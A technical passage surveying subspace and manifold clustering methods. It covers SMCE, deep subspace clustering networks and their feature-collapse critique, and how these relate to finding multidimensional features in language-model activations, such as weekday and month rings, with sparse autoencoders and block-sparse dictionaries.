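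On the two circles, the neighbours of $(1, 0)$ at $\pm 10°$ are in almost opposite directions from it. Because the circle curves, these directions don't cancel exactly, and with a weight of 0.5 on each they sum to a vector of length 0.087. Weight on $(2, 0)$ would cancel this remainder, but that point is almost six times as far away as the neighbours. For $\lambda$ above about 14, the program leaves the remainder as error and uses only the two neighbours, which are on the correct circle.

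The number of nonzero weights also estimates the local dimension. A point close to the affine span of $d + 1$ neighbours needs about $d + 1$ weights, so the two weights here indicate a one-dimensional curve. The user need not choose the number of neighbours, which can differ from point to point. Spectral clustering of the resulting graph gives the groups, and the eigenvectors give low-dimensional coordinates for the points in each group, which are the "embedding" in the method's name.

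Elhamifar and Vidal, in *Learning All by Selecting A Few*, tested the method on photographs of two people's faces under changing light. They first measured how many photographs have at least one photograph of the other person among their $K$ nearest neighbours:

| $K$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs affected | 3.9% | 10.2% | 23.4% | 35.2% | 57.0% | 64.8% |

A graph with a fixed number of neighbours therefore contains many false edges unless that number is very small. SMCE separated the two people, and its embedding of each person's photographs varied with the direction and strength of the light. According to Elhamifar and Vidal's 2011 paper, SMCE can also handle uneven sampling and manifolds with holes.

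### Crossings and sparse samples

Both the distance penalty and the assumption of local flatness can cause errors. In the earlier example of two crossing lines, with points every 0.1 along both axes, SMCE fits $(0.1, 0)$ exactly by putting a weight of 0.41 on $(0.2, 0)$ and 0.29 on each of $(0, 0.1)$ and $(0, -0.1)$. More than half of the weight is on the wrong line, because those two points are closer than $(-0.1, 0)$, the nearest correct point on the other side. Ordinary sparse subspace clustering avoids this error because it scales the points to unit length and ignores distance.

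In *Sparse Representation for Manifold Clustering and Dimensionality Reduction*, Elhamifar criticised older methods for choosing neighbours from the wrong manifold, and proposed selecting them by manifold rather than by distance. SMCE uses both criteria, so it still makes this error where manifolds cross.

Sparse sampling causes a different error. If each of the two circles has only six points, at intervals of 60°, then $(1, 0)$ is at distance 1 from its two neighbours on its own circle and from $(2, 0)$ on the other. The program gives all three points a weight of 1/3 for every $\lambda$, because their directions cancel and no other point is as close. The weight on $(2, 0)$ links the circles, and the three nonzero weights give an estimated dimension of 2 instead of 1.

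The number of points a manifold needs depends on its curvature. If a curve bends like a circle of radius $1/\kappa$ and a point's neighbours on either side are at distance $\zeta$ from it, the line through those neighbours misses the point by $\kappa\zeta^2/2$, so halving $\zeta$ cuts the gap to a quarter. On the inner circle, the gap is 0.015 with points every 10° and 0.5 with points every 60°.

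SMCE had no guarantee until Shinde, Ding and colleagues (2024) analysed a relaxed version in *Geometric Analysis of Nonlinear Manifold Clustering*. This version penalises weights that do not sum to one instead of forbidding them. For noise-free points on smooth manifolds, they prove that the program uses only points from the correct manifold under conditions similar to those for subspaces. The nearest $d + 1$ points on that manifold must be close and well spread, relative to the curvature, and points on other manifolds must be far enough from the affine span of those neighbours. The penalty $\lambda$ must also lie in a certain interval.

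Even simple curves need many points to satisfy these conditions. Shinde and colleagues placed two knotted closed curves in 100 dimensions, with 40 points on the first and a varying number on the second. With 120 points on the second curve, the interval was empty, and with 150, no $\lambda$ fell inside it. With 160 and 200 points, some values of $\lambda$ satisfied the theorem.

### An autoencoder with a self-expressive layer

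One can also map the data to a space where each manifold becomes a subspace, instead of working locally. The self-expression program with squared errors depends on the data only through the inner products $X^\top X$, so one can replace them with a kernel, a function that gives inner products in some other space. But there is no general rule for choosing a kernel that flattens the manifolds. On photographs of 38 people from Extended Yale B, a kernel version of the sparse method had an error of 27.8%, no better than the ordinary version's 27.5%.

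Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Subspace Clustering Networks*, who report those two figures, learn the map instead. They use an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that turns each data point into a vector of features and a decoder that rebuilds the point from them. Let $Z$ be the matrix of features. The decoder receives $ZC$ rather than $Z$, so it has to rebuild each image from a combination of the features of other images. The network minimises

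$$\frac12 \|X - \hat X\|_F^2 + \lambda_1 \Omega(C) + \frac{\lambda_2}{2} \|Z - ZC\|_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_{ii} = 0,$$

where $\hat X$ is the decoder's output and $\Omega$ penalises either absolute or squared weights. The coefficient matrix $C$ is itself a layer of the network, the self-expressive layer. Training has three steps:

1. Train the autoencoder alone, without the self-expressive layer.
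2. Insert the layer and train all the parameters together by gradient descent, with the whole data set in one batch.
3. Post-process $C$ and apply spectral clustering.

With 2,432 photographs, $C$ has 5.9 million entries, while the encoder and decoder together have about 15,000 parameters. Ji and colleagues reported an error of 2.7% on the 38 people when penalizing squared weights and 3.3% when penalizing absolute weights. The best competing method, a dense one with a squared penalty, had an error of 11.6%. Using features from the autoencoder alone reduced the older sparse method's error only from 27.5% to 25.3% and raised the dense method's to 12.7%. Ji and colleagues took this as evidence for training the autoencoder and $C$ together.

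Later variants mostly kept this design. *Deep Multimodal Subspace Clustering Networks* (2018) extends it to several kinds of data, and *Deep Closed-Form Subspace Clustering* (2019) uses a closed-form solution for the weights. *Maximum Entropy Subspace Clustering Network* (2020) argues that sparse and low-rank penalties ignore the connectivity within each subspace, and favours high-entropy weights, which are spread more evenly. *A mini-batch training strategy for deep subspace clustering networks* (2025) removes the need to put the whole data set in one batch.

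### How the objective can fall without finding subspaces

The theorems about self-expression assume fixed data and describe the optimal $C$. In a deep network the features can change too, and Haeffele and colleagues show that this undermines the objective.

The simplest problem is scale. Suppose the last encoder layer is linear, or a ReLU layer, which sets negative values to zero. Multiply its weights by $t$, a number between 0 and 1, so that the features become $tZ$. Replace $C$ by $\mu C$, with $\mu$ also between 0 and 1, and divide the weights of the first decoder layer by $t\mu$. The decoder's output is unchanged, because the factors cancel, but the rest of the objective becomes

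$$\lambda_1 \Omega(\mu C) + \frac{\lambda_2 t^2}{2} \|Z - \mu ZC\|_F^2,$$

which goes to zero as $t$ and $\mu$ do. Shrinking the features by a factor of 10, with $C$ fixed, removes 99% of the self-expression error without changing their arrangement at all. The objective can always be lowered further in this way, so it has no minimum.

Haeffele and colleagues observed this when they ran Ji and colleagues' code on Extended Yale B. The features shrank throughout training. For the person they examined, the photographs' features from the autoencoder alone were closest to a linear subspace, the original photographs were farther from one, and the features after joint training were farthest. Since training never settles, the result may depend on when it stops. Ji and colleagues set the number of passes through the data in advance, using a formula that includes the number of people.

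Limiting the size of the decoder's weights, or normalising the features, stops the shrinking. But normalised features can still collapse in other ways. Suppose we require an exact fit, penalise absolute weights, and keep only the total squared length of the features above some minimum. Let the features have lengths $\ell_1 \geq \ell_2 \geq \dots \geq \ell_N$. Expressing the longest one through the others costs at least $\ell_1/\ell_2$, and expressing the $k$-th longest costs at least $\ell_k/\ell_1$. The total cost is therefore at least

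$$\frac{\ell_1}{\ell_2} + \frac{\ell_2}{\ell_1} + \sum_{k=3}^{N} \frac{\ell_k}{\ell_1} \;\geq\; 2,$$

with equality only if the two longest features have the same length and all the others are zero. At the optimum, two features are copies of each other, up to sign, and the rest sit at the origin. Requiring a minimum length for each coordinate across the data set gives the same result. With a squared or nuclear-norm penalty on $C$, all the features end up on one line.

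Giving every feature the same length rules out zeros, but in the best solution, each feature then has a copy or an opposite somewhere in the data. This match need not come from the same group, so photographs of two different people could form a pair, or all the photographs could merge into one point.

The decoder does not prevent this, even though it has to rebuild different images from their features, because it can tell features apart when they differ only slightly. Haeffele and colleagues prove that even networks with one hidden layer can rebuild the data exactly from features that are close together. The encoder shrinks the data and adds a large constant vector, which puts all the features close together at any chosen length, and the decoder reverses both steps.

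These results describe optimal solutions, which training might never reach. To check whether it does, Haeffele and colleagues trained small networks on 100 noise-free points from two parabolas in a plane. When they fixed the total length of the features, all but two features moved close to the origin, and those two lay on a common line. When they instead encouraged each feature to have unit length, all the features ended up on one line, and most were nearly identical.

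### How much comes from post-processing

The collapse argument does not explain how Ji and colleagues got such low errors. Haeffele and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to step 3. The post-processing sets small entries of $C$ to zero, computes the shape interaction matrix of the result and raises its entries to a power. They repeated the experiments with and without this step and gave the same step to two simpler methods. The first applies least-squares self-expression to the original images. The second applies it to features from the autoencoder before joint training. The table gives clustering errors, including those on ORL, a set of 400 photographs of 40 people with different facial expressions:

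| Data | Post-processing | Original images | Autoencoder alone | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Yale B | Yes | 5.6% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| | No | 31.3% | 28.0% | 40.9% |
| Coil-100 | Yes | 33.5% | 31.7% | 35.0% |
| | No | 52.5% | 55.2% | 54.3% |
| ORL | Yes | 21.9% | 16.6% | 15.9% |
| | No | 27.3% | 26.3% | 26.5% |

On Extended Yale B, post-processing reduces the full network's error by almost 38 percentage points. Clustering the original photographs with the same post-processing gives an error of 5.6%, which closes most of the gap between the older methods and the deep network without using a network. Joint training beats the autoencoder alone in only two of the six rows, by less than one point each time.

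In this comparison, Haeffele and colleagues used the true labels to choose the penalty for the original images, which favours that baseline, but they did not adjust the post-processing for either baseline, which favours the full network. The autoencoder does seem useful on ORL, where its features cut the error by about five points with post-processing, but those features come from step 1, before self-expression is introduced.

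### Objectives that resist collapse

Maximal coding rate reduction replaces self-expression with an objective that penalises collapse directly. For $N$ features of unit length in $d$ dimensions, the coding rate

$$R(Z) = \frac12 \log\det\!\Big(I + \frac{d}{N\epsilon^2} ZZ^\top\Big)$$

estimates how much information it takes to store each feature to within an error $\epsilon$. It is large when the features spread over many directions. If $Z_k$ contains the $N_k$ features in group $k$, the objective is to maximise

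$$\Delta R = R(Z) - \sum_k \frac{N_k}{N} R(Z_k),$$

which favours features that are spread out as a whole but compact within each group.

Suppose two groups of equal size lie on two lines in a plane, and $\epsilon^2 = 0.1$. If the lines are perpendicular, $R(Z)$ is 2.40 and each group has a rate of 1.52, so $\Delta R = 0.88$. At an angle of 60°, $\Delta R$ falls to 0.76, and if both groups collapse onto the same line, it is zero. When the length of the features is fixed, scaling alone cannot change the objective, so neither the scaling argument nor the argument about merged points applies to coding rate reduction.

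However, it does not guarantee the right groups. In clustering, the labels are unknown, so the method must learn them along with the features. A network flexible enough to send each point anywhere could put two arbitrary groups of equal size on the perpendicular lines and also reach 0.88. Clustering versions therefore need some other link to the data, such as good starting features or a requirement that altered copies of the same image stay together.

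PRO-DSC, which had the lowest errors on CLIP features, keeps self-expression and adds a regulariser on the learned features. Meng and colleagues prove that this prevents collapse and that the features lie on a union of subspaces. To their knowledge, it is the first deep subspace clustering method with such a guarantee. The proof addresses the theoretical part of the critique more fully than normalisation does, although these subspaces need not match the true categories.

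The evidence on post-processing is less complete. Every method in the CLIP comparison started from the same features, so the CLIP features do not explain PRO-DSC's lead over the elastic net. But PRO-DSC also rescales the rows and columns of its weight matrix as part of the model. To separate the effect of the learned features from that of the graph, one would have to apply the same rescaling to the elastic net's weights. The same applies to LoomSC, which squares the entries of $C$.

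The 2025 mini-batch method addresses memory use but not collapse. Its paper still describes the autoencoder with a self-expressive layer as a way to learn features suited to subspace clustering, which Haeffele and colleagues dispute.

Shinde and colleagues avoid collapse by not training the features with the clustering objective. They report that on the CIFAR image collections, their version of SMCE consistently outperformed subspace clustering methods and was only marginally worse than deep networks. The method's guarantee assumes noise-free points on smooth, well-separated manifolds, which nobody can verify for natural images.

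## One subspace per point or a sum of many

Sparse subspace clustering assumes that each data point lies in one subspace, but superposition adds many features together in one activation. If the columns of $V_i$ are an orthonormal basis of feature $i$'s subspace, and $z_i$ holds the coordinates within it, the two models are

$$\text{clustering:} \;\; x = V_i z_i \;\text{ for one } i, \qquad\qquad \text{superposition:} \;\; x = \sum_{i \in S} V_i z_i,$$

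where $S$ is the set of active features. The models agree if $S$ never has more than one member. Mixtures fitted to activations, such as the factor analyzers of Shafran and colleagues, make the same assumption, as Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, point out.

### Too many sets to cluster

Formally, superposition also gives a union of subspaces, with one subspace for each possible set $S$. The trouble is the number of sets. With 1,000 two-dimensional features, of which 20 are active at a time, there are

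$$\binom{1000}{20} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{41}$$

sets, and each spans up to 40 dimensions. If the active features are random, the chance that any two of a billion activations have the same set is about $10^{-24}$. Clustering needs at least 41 activations per set, one more than the dimension. Features in real text co-occur, so some sets will be more common than this, but the gap is far too large for that to close it.

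Some of the subspaces are also very close together. If two sets of active features differ in one feature, their subspaces share 38 of their 40 dimensions, which gives a normalised affinity of at least 0.97. But about two thirds of random pairs of activations have no active feature in common.

When each activation is a sum of parts from several subspaces, self-expression can still write it as a combination of other activations. In GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 768-dimensional activations, any 768 linearly independent activations can express every other one exactly. But a link between two activations no longer means that they share a subspace. An activation may link to one that shares its weekday, to another that shares its topic, and to several more that only cancel unwanted contributions. Fel and colleagues make the same objection to sparse subspace clustering, arguing that a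 point in a sum of subspaces breaks the similarity graph, or at least changes its meaning.

If all 20 contributions to an activation have equal length and are perpendicular, two activations that share one feature with exactly the same value have a cosine of 0.05. This is barely above the absolute cosine of about 0.04 that is typical for random vectors in 768 dimensions.

### Three planes with two active

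Three perpendicular planes $A$, $B$ and $C$ in six dimensions have bases $(e_1, e_2)$, $(e_3, e_4)$ and $(e_5, e_6)$. If each data point is the sum of one unit vector from each of two planes, the data lie in the union of three 4-dimensional subspaces, $A+B$, $A+C$ and $B+C$.

Consider $x = e_1 + e_3$, which lies in $A+B$. Suppose the nearest other points in $A+B$ are $u_+$ and $u_-$, which we get by rotating both parts of $x$ by 30° in one direction or the other. Then

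$$x = \frac{u_+ + u_-}{2\cos 30°},$$

at a cost of 1.15. The vector $w = x/(2\cos 30°)$ is a dual certificate for this solution. Its inner product is 1 with $u_+$ and $u_-$, but at most 0.58 with any point in $A+C$ or $B+C$, because such a point shares only one plane with $x$. The $\ell_1$ program therefore links $x$ only to points in $A+B$.

If the rotation is 70°, the $\ell_1$ norm of the coefficients within $A+B$ rises to 2.92. If the data also contain $e_1 + e_5$ and $e_3 - e_5$, these points sum to $x$ with an $\ell_1$ norm of 2, because their components in $C$ cancel. The program then uses these points from the other two subspaces.

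With enough data, clustering succeeds, but it finds three pairs of planes rather than three individual planes. If the points are spread evenly around both circles, PCA on the cluster $A+B$ does not separate $A$ from $B$, because the variance is the same in all four dimensions. Intersecting the spans of $A+B$ and $A+C$ still recovers $A$. With 1,000 features and 20 active, no realistic data set could fill the clusters this would require.

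### When clustering could still work

Clustering could find a feature's subspace if that feature contributed most of the activation's length, with the other features acting as noise. Wang and Xu's guarantee for arbitrary noise would require the feature's contribution to be at least nine times as long as the sum of the others, although random noise does less harm. If an activation is the sum of 20 perpendicular contributions of equal length, the sum of any 19 is 4.4 times as long as the remaining one. A component that is large in every activation, such as the overall mean, does not help because it does not distinguish the groups.

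The evidence on dominance in language models is indirect. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) trained an autoencoder with grouped latents on the 4,096-dimensional activations from layer 8 of Mistral-7B. They selected eight groups that responded to month names, and two of these accounted for 67% of the eight groups' summed lengths at those tokens. The total excludes all other groups active at the same tokens, so it does not show that the month dominates the activation.

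Another option is to restrict the data to contexts that keep the other features fixed. On controlled prompts with GPT-2 Small, Dalili and Mahdavi needed 14 principal components to explain 90% of the variance for terms about time and 33 for geographical terms. Both numbers are small compared with the 768 dimensions of the model's activations but much larger than 2, so the prompts still mix several kinds of variation.

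Another method is to subtract what the activations share. If the same sentence is written with each of the twelve months, each activation may be the sum of a sentence part and a month part. In that case, subtracting the sentence's mean activation over the months leaves only the month part plus a constant. After this subtraction, the months and the days of the week form rings in the first principal components of Mistral-7B's activations. The method works less well the more the sentence changes how the model represents the month.

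Controlled prompts and subtraction both require someone to choose the feature first, so they can confirm that a suspected feature has several dimensions but cannot find unknown features in ordinary text.

Dalili and Mahdavi also tried ordinary web text, running K-means with 256 clusters on 120,000 GPT-2 activations and fitting a 16-dimensional subspace to each cluster. Projecting each held-out activation onto the span of up to 16 of these subspaces captured 84.0% of the variance, compared with 74.5% for a single 256-dimensional PCA. Since the method could combine different subspaces for each activation, this is evidence for useful local structure but not that each activation lies in a single subspace.

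### Covering a plane with single directions

An ordinary SAE assumes a sum, but a sum of single directions. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a lower bound on how many directions it needs for one feature of dimension $d$. They assume that:

1. the feature occurs alone and without noise, with vectors of fixed length $t$;
2. these vectors fill at least a small cap of directions in the $d$-dimensional subspace;
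3. the SAE uses at most $k$ latents for each input, with $k < d$;
4. the error never exceeds $\varepsilon$.

The number of directions is then at least

$$N \geq C \left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k},$$

where $C$ depends on $d$, $k$ and the size of the cap. In a plane with $k = 1$, a direction can represent every vector within an angle of $\arcsin(\varepsilon/t)$ from its line. For an error of 10%, that is 5.7° on either side, so covering the plane takes 16 directions. For an error of 1%, it takes 158. With one latent per input, cutting the error to a tenth multiplies the bound by $10^{d-1}$, so the growth is exponential in the dimension. In a plane it is only proportional to $1/\varepsilon$.

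The third assumption matters most, because if $k$ is at least $d$, a basis of $d$ directions represents the feature exactly. Two latents are enough for a plane if their activities can be negative, and four are enough if they cannot. Real SAEs often have dozens of active latents per token, so two could be used for the days of the week. Dalili and Mahdavi extend the bound to sums of features, but in the extension $k$ limits the number of latents for the whole activation. The extension therefore does not apply to a plane in their GPT-2 tests, where the SAEs had 30 to 240 active latents. The second assumption also excludes a thin curve that winds through three or more dimensions.

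An SAE may also split a feature when it has enough latents for a basis of the feature's subspace, because extra latents can lower the training objective. Suppose the latents include the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the objective penalises the sum of absolute activities. As with the three lines in a plane, an extra latent along the diagonal lowers the sum for $(0.71, 0.71)$ from 1.41 to 1. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding any new direction within the feature's subspace lowers the objective if the penalty is small enough, the data cover the whole sphere evenly and the activities are optimal for each input. The proof does not cover TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty and keep a fixed number of the most active latents.

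Their synthetic test does use a TopK SAE. Each data point was the sum of four features from a set of 256, with dimensions between 1 and 16. When the SAE's budget fell from 64 active latents per data point to 32, the number of latents that shared a 16-dimensional feature rose from 32 to 647, and the variance explained within that feature's subspace fell from 93% to 47%. For 4-dimensional features, the number of latents stayed at about 8. This fits the theory's emphasis on the budget, since 64 latents allow 16 for each active feature and 32 allow only eight.

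### Sparse sums of subspaces

The remedy in both papers is to sort latents into blocks that switch on and off together. Fel and colleagues call their versions block-sparse featurizers, and Dalili and Mahdavi call theirs a subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA). The ideal objective is

$$\min_{z} \; \frac12 \Big\| x - \sum_g D_g z_g \Big\|^2 + \lambda \cdot \#\{g : z_g \neq 0\},$$

where the columns of $D_g$ span the subspace of block $g$. An active block costs $\lambda$ however many of its coordinates are nonzero, so representing a point on a diagonal within a plane costs no more than representing one on an axis.

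Fel and colleagues derive this objective from a probabilistic model. Each block is independently inactive with probability $1 - \pi$, and otherwise its coordinates are uniform in a ball. With Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the most probable coordinates minimise the objective with

$$\lambda = \sigma^2 \log\!\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \cdot \text{volume of the ball}\right).$$

Finding the best set of blocks is NP-hard in general, so a trained encoder approximates it in one pass. Fel and colleagues compare three designs:

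- The vanilla version computes coordinates for every block and keeps the $k$ blocks whose coordinate vectors are longest.
- The Grassmannian version does the same, but uses one orthonormal basis per block for both encoding and decoding.
- The group lasso version shortens every block's vector by a learned threshold, sets blocks below the threshold to zero and penalises the sum of the lengths.

They tested these on synthetic sums with known parts. The data had 128 features in 128 dimensions, half of them lines and half curved shapes such as circles and spheres, with four active at a time. A single block recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of its matching feature, compared with 99% for a method given the true subspaces. A TopK SAE recovered 53%, even when several of its latents could be counted together.

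The mixture of factor analyzers recovered only 38%, since it models each point with one component. Recovery rose to 88% when Fel and colleagues chose several of its subspaces for each point and fitted their sum by least squares, with an optional short round of retraining. The subspaces were better than the first score suggests, probably because among points where one feature is active, each other feature is active only about 2% of the time. The other features then resemble noise spread over many directions, and the common feature stands out. A method that assigns each point to one subspace may therefore learn roughly the right subspaces from points that are sums, even though its assignments are wrong.

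### Results on vision models

Fel and colleagues tested block-sparse featurizers only on vision models. On DINOv3, a network trained on images without captions, they measured how many bits it takes to describe an activation to a given accuracy, counting the choice of blocks, their coordinates, the remaining error and the dictionary. The Grassmannian version needed the fewest bits when its blocks had two to four dimensions. Each comparison held the number of active blocks fixed, so the one-dimensional version, which is an ordinary SAE, had fewer coordinates available. The vanilla version did best with blocks of one to three dimensions, so single directions were sometimes best.

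Fel, Kowal and Byun conclude in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a summary for the interpretability company Goodfire, that most visual concepts have two to four dimensions. They base this on the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, which stayed near 3 even for blocks of 16 dimensions. But the paper also reports an effective rank, which gives weaker directions more influence and was about 10 for 16-dimensional blocks in the vanilla and Grassmannian versions. The blocks have a few strong directions and many weaker ones, so the number of dimensions depends on how much variance counts as negligible.

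In the image classifier InceptionV1, one block responded to curves at every orientation. As the curve's orientation made one full turn, the block's output circled once in one plane, twice in a second and three times in a third. These planes accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, so the block used at least six dimensions to represent a single angle.

Fel and colleagues suspect that applying block sparsity directly to language would be a poor match, because the structure there may be hierarchical or change over time.

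### Results on language models

SASA applies block sparsity to language models anyway. It keeps the $s$ blocks with the longest coordinate vectors and minimises

$$\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \| h_i - D\,a(h_i) \|^2 + \lambda \sum_g \| D_g E_g \|_*,$$

where $h_i$ is an activation, $a(h_i)$ holds the coordinates of the active blocks, and $E_g$ and $D_g$ are the encoder and decoder of block $g$. The nuclear norm discourages a block from using more dimensions than it needs. In a synthetic test, it reduced the average rank of blocks for one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, which is still too high, and left blocks for eight-dimensional features almost unchanged.

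Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, with 4,096 blocks of six dimensions and 20 active blocks per token. They compared it with three kinds of ordinary SAE that had the same number of decoder directions and active latents. "Absorption" measures how much other latents carry a feature when its main latents should:

| Measure | SASA | Best ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Model performance kept after reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.7% |
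| Absorption, first letters of words | 11.3% | 21.7% |
| Absorption, ten families such as months and colours | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in predicting the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Accuracy of written explanations | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The comparison on families favours SASA because it treats a six-dimensional block as one unit but scores each SAE latent separately. With two-dimensional blocks, SASA's absorption on families rose to 43.4%, close to the best SAE's. Predicting the family member, such as which month a token names, is a fairer test because every method could use at most six directions per family. The result of that test supports the claim that a block keeps together information that an SAE scatters.

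In Mistral-7B, the months formed a complete ring within one block. Removing the month block's subspace from the activation lowered the total probability of month names as the next word from 86% to 41%, while removing the weekday block's subspace lowered it only to 85%. But a block can cover several concepts. One block in GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons, which occupied different regions of its six-dimensional subspace.

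The theory behind SASA covers only one feature at a time. If a feature occurs alone and covers its sphere evenly, then for a suitable $\lambda$ every optimal solution uses one block that spans the feature's subspace. For sums of features, Dalili and Mahdavi cite a guarantee for a different, greedy algorithm that is given the subspaces. The guarantee requires every cosine between vectors in different subspaces to be below $1/(2s-1)$, where $s$ is the number of active features. For 20 active features, this bound is 0.026. No arrangement of 1,000 planes in 768 dimensions satisfies it, because the largest cosine is always at least 0.028.

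### Splitting the space into orthogonal parts

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) assumes a more restrictive sum, in which features fall into groups, such as the possible values of "previous word", and at most one feature in each group is active at a time. Each group has its own subspace, and these subspaces are orthogonal and together span the whole space.

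This restores the clustering model inside each part. An activation's projection onto one group's subspace contains at most one feature, so if each feature is a direction, the projections lie on a union of lines. One could then apply subspace clustering to each part separately.

To find the parts, Huang and Hahn learn an orthogonal matrix $R$ that rotates the activations, then divide the rotated coordinates into consecutive blocks. They choose $R$ to minimise

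$$\frac1N \sum_{s} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \min_{m \neq n} \, \mathrm{dist}\big( (R h_n)^{(s)}, (R h_m)^{(s)} \big),$$

where $(Rh_n)^{(s)}$ is the part of activation $n$ in block $s$. In other words, each activation should have a close neighbour within every block. For example, suppose two independent coordinates each take ten values, and the data contain all 100 combinations. Along either coordinate, every point coincides with nine others, so the nearest-neighbour distance is zero. After a rotation by a typical angle, all 100 projections differ and the distances become positive. The algorithm starts with small blocks of equal size and merges two blocks when they remain strongly dependent.

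In a synthetic test with two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions, the method recovered the two 6-dimensional subspaces almost perfectly. For GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn used five pieces of information, such as the previous word, whose role in the model was known from earlier work. They replaced one subspace's values at a time with those from another input and measured how concentrated the effect on the output was in a few subspaces. On a scale from 0 (evenly spread) to 1 (all in one subspace), the method's subspaces averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces made by grouping SAE latents and 0.21 for a random rotation. For the name of a sentence's subject, however, the method's unadjusted score was 0.50, lower than the 0.74 for the grouped latents.

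Huang and Hahn also tested two larger language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, on prompts that contradict a well-known fact. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, one 256-dimensional subspace mainly affected whether the model used its own knowledge, and a 64-dimensional one mainly affected whether it copied from the prompt. They caution that the detailed mechanisms in these models are unknown.

The subspaces are too large to isolate a ring of weekdays. The search began with blocks of at least 32 dimensions, so it could find at most 24 subspaces in GPT-2 Small. Smaller blocks would help, but because the blocks are orthogonal, their dimensions can add up to at most 768. Any further features have to share a subspace, and under the model they can do so only if they are never active together.

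## Grouping dictionary latents to find multidimensional features

One can search a trained SAE for latents that describe the same multidimensional feature, instead of training a dictionary with built-in blocks. The union-of-subspaces model suits decoder directions better than activations, because each decoder direction should belong to only one feature. If a feature occupies a plane, the decoder directions of its latents should all lie in that plane.

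### Irreducible features

Any two one-dimensional features span a plane, so a plane alone is not evidence of a two-dimensional feature. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature $f$ reducible if some rotation and shift turns it into a pair $(a, b)$ of lower-dimensional parts with one of these properties:

- The parts are statistically independent, so $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$.
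- The distribution is a mixture of two pieces that do not overlap, and $b = 0$ throughout one of them.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift turns it into independent parts or a mixture. The paper's examples are latitude and longitude for independent parts and, for a mixture, an encoding of dog breeds in which each breed has its own axis and only one is active at a time. A ring is irreducible. Its coordinates are not independent, because one narrows the other down to two values, and it is not a mixture, because no straight line contains more than two of its points.

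Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues compute two scores for a two-dimensional cloud:

$$S(f) = \min_{\text{rotations}} I(a; b), \qquad M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c} \; P\Big( |v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v \cdot f + c)^2]} \Big).$$

The separability index $S$ is the mutual information between the two coordinates at the angle where it is smallest. They try 1,000 angles and estimate the information on a $40 \times 40$ grid. The mixture index $M_\epsilon$ is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow straight band, which they find by gradient descent. An irreducible feature should have a high $S$ and a low $M_\epsilon$. Engels and colleagues report these values:

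| Cloud | Mixture index | Separability index (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, independent parts | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Synthetic, mixture | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Synthetic, irreducible | 0.18 | 2.68 |
| Days of the week in GPT-2 Small | 0.48 | 0.95 |

The days of the week fall between the synthetic mixture and the synthetic irreducible feature. Their points form a separate clump for each day, and a band can run through whole clumps, which raises the mixture index. The days count as irreducible mainly because they score better on both measures than typical clusters of latents do.

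### From decoder directions to a cloud of points

A large SAE tends to learn many closely spaced latents around a ring, because extra latents within a feature's plane can lower the training objective. When Engels and colleagues trained SAEs on a single circle, the sparsity loss was 1.93 with two latents and about 1.27 with ten. The ten directions differed between training runs because all positions on a circle are equivalent.

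This suggests a search in three steps:

1. Cluster the latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions.
2. For each cluster, run the SAE on many activations, set every latent outside the cluster to zero and rebuild the activation. Skip activations for which no latent in the cluster is active.
3. Apply PCA to the rebuilt vectors, then inspect the plots or compute the two scores.

Step 2 deals with superposition. If an activation encodes a weekday, a topic and a grammatical role, this step keeps only the weekday, provided that the SAE represents the three with different latents.

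In a test on two perpendicular circles in ten dimensions, the method recovered both almost exactly. But each data point lay on only one circle, so the data lay in a union of two independent planes. Sparse subspace clustering could have separated them without an SAE, and the test does not show that the method can undo superposition.

The simplest version of step 1 links two latents if their cosine exceeds a threshold, and takes the connected components as clusters. The spans of different clusters need not be nearly orthogonal, although Engels and colleagues argue that they are. Suppose three latents lie in one plane at 0°, 30° and 100°, and the threshold is 0.5. The first two have a cosine of 0.87, so they are linked, and together they span the plane. The third has cosines of −0.17 and 0.34 with them, so it forms a separate cluster in the same plane.

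### Five circles in about 2,500 clusters

Engels and colleagues used spectral clustering to group about 25,000 latents from layer 7 of GPT-2 Small into 1,000 clusters, then looked at roughly 500. Three contained clear circles, for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component corresponded to how strongly the feature was active, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

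Spectral clustering was impractical for the 65,536 latents of their SAE on layer 8 of Mistral 7B, so they linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours and removed links with a cosine below 0.5. This gave about 2,700 clusters, of which they inspected about 2,000. They found the days and the months again, but no other obviously interesting and clearly irreducible feature. If the threshold is too low, the weekday latents merge into one huge cluster, and if it is too high, they separate. The weekday cluster was fairly stable between these extremes.

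Ranking clusters by the two scores can narrow the search. When Engels and colleagues ranked all 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by $S \times (1 - M_\epsilon)$, the clusters for days of the week, years and months came 9th, 15th and 28th. The months cluster fell to 105th when they combined the scores another way. The researchers do not know why they found so few interpretable cases. They may have missed the meaning of some high-scoring clusters, other features may need more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak, or few such features may exist.

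### Calendar arithmetic

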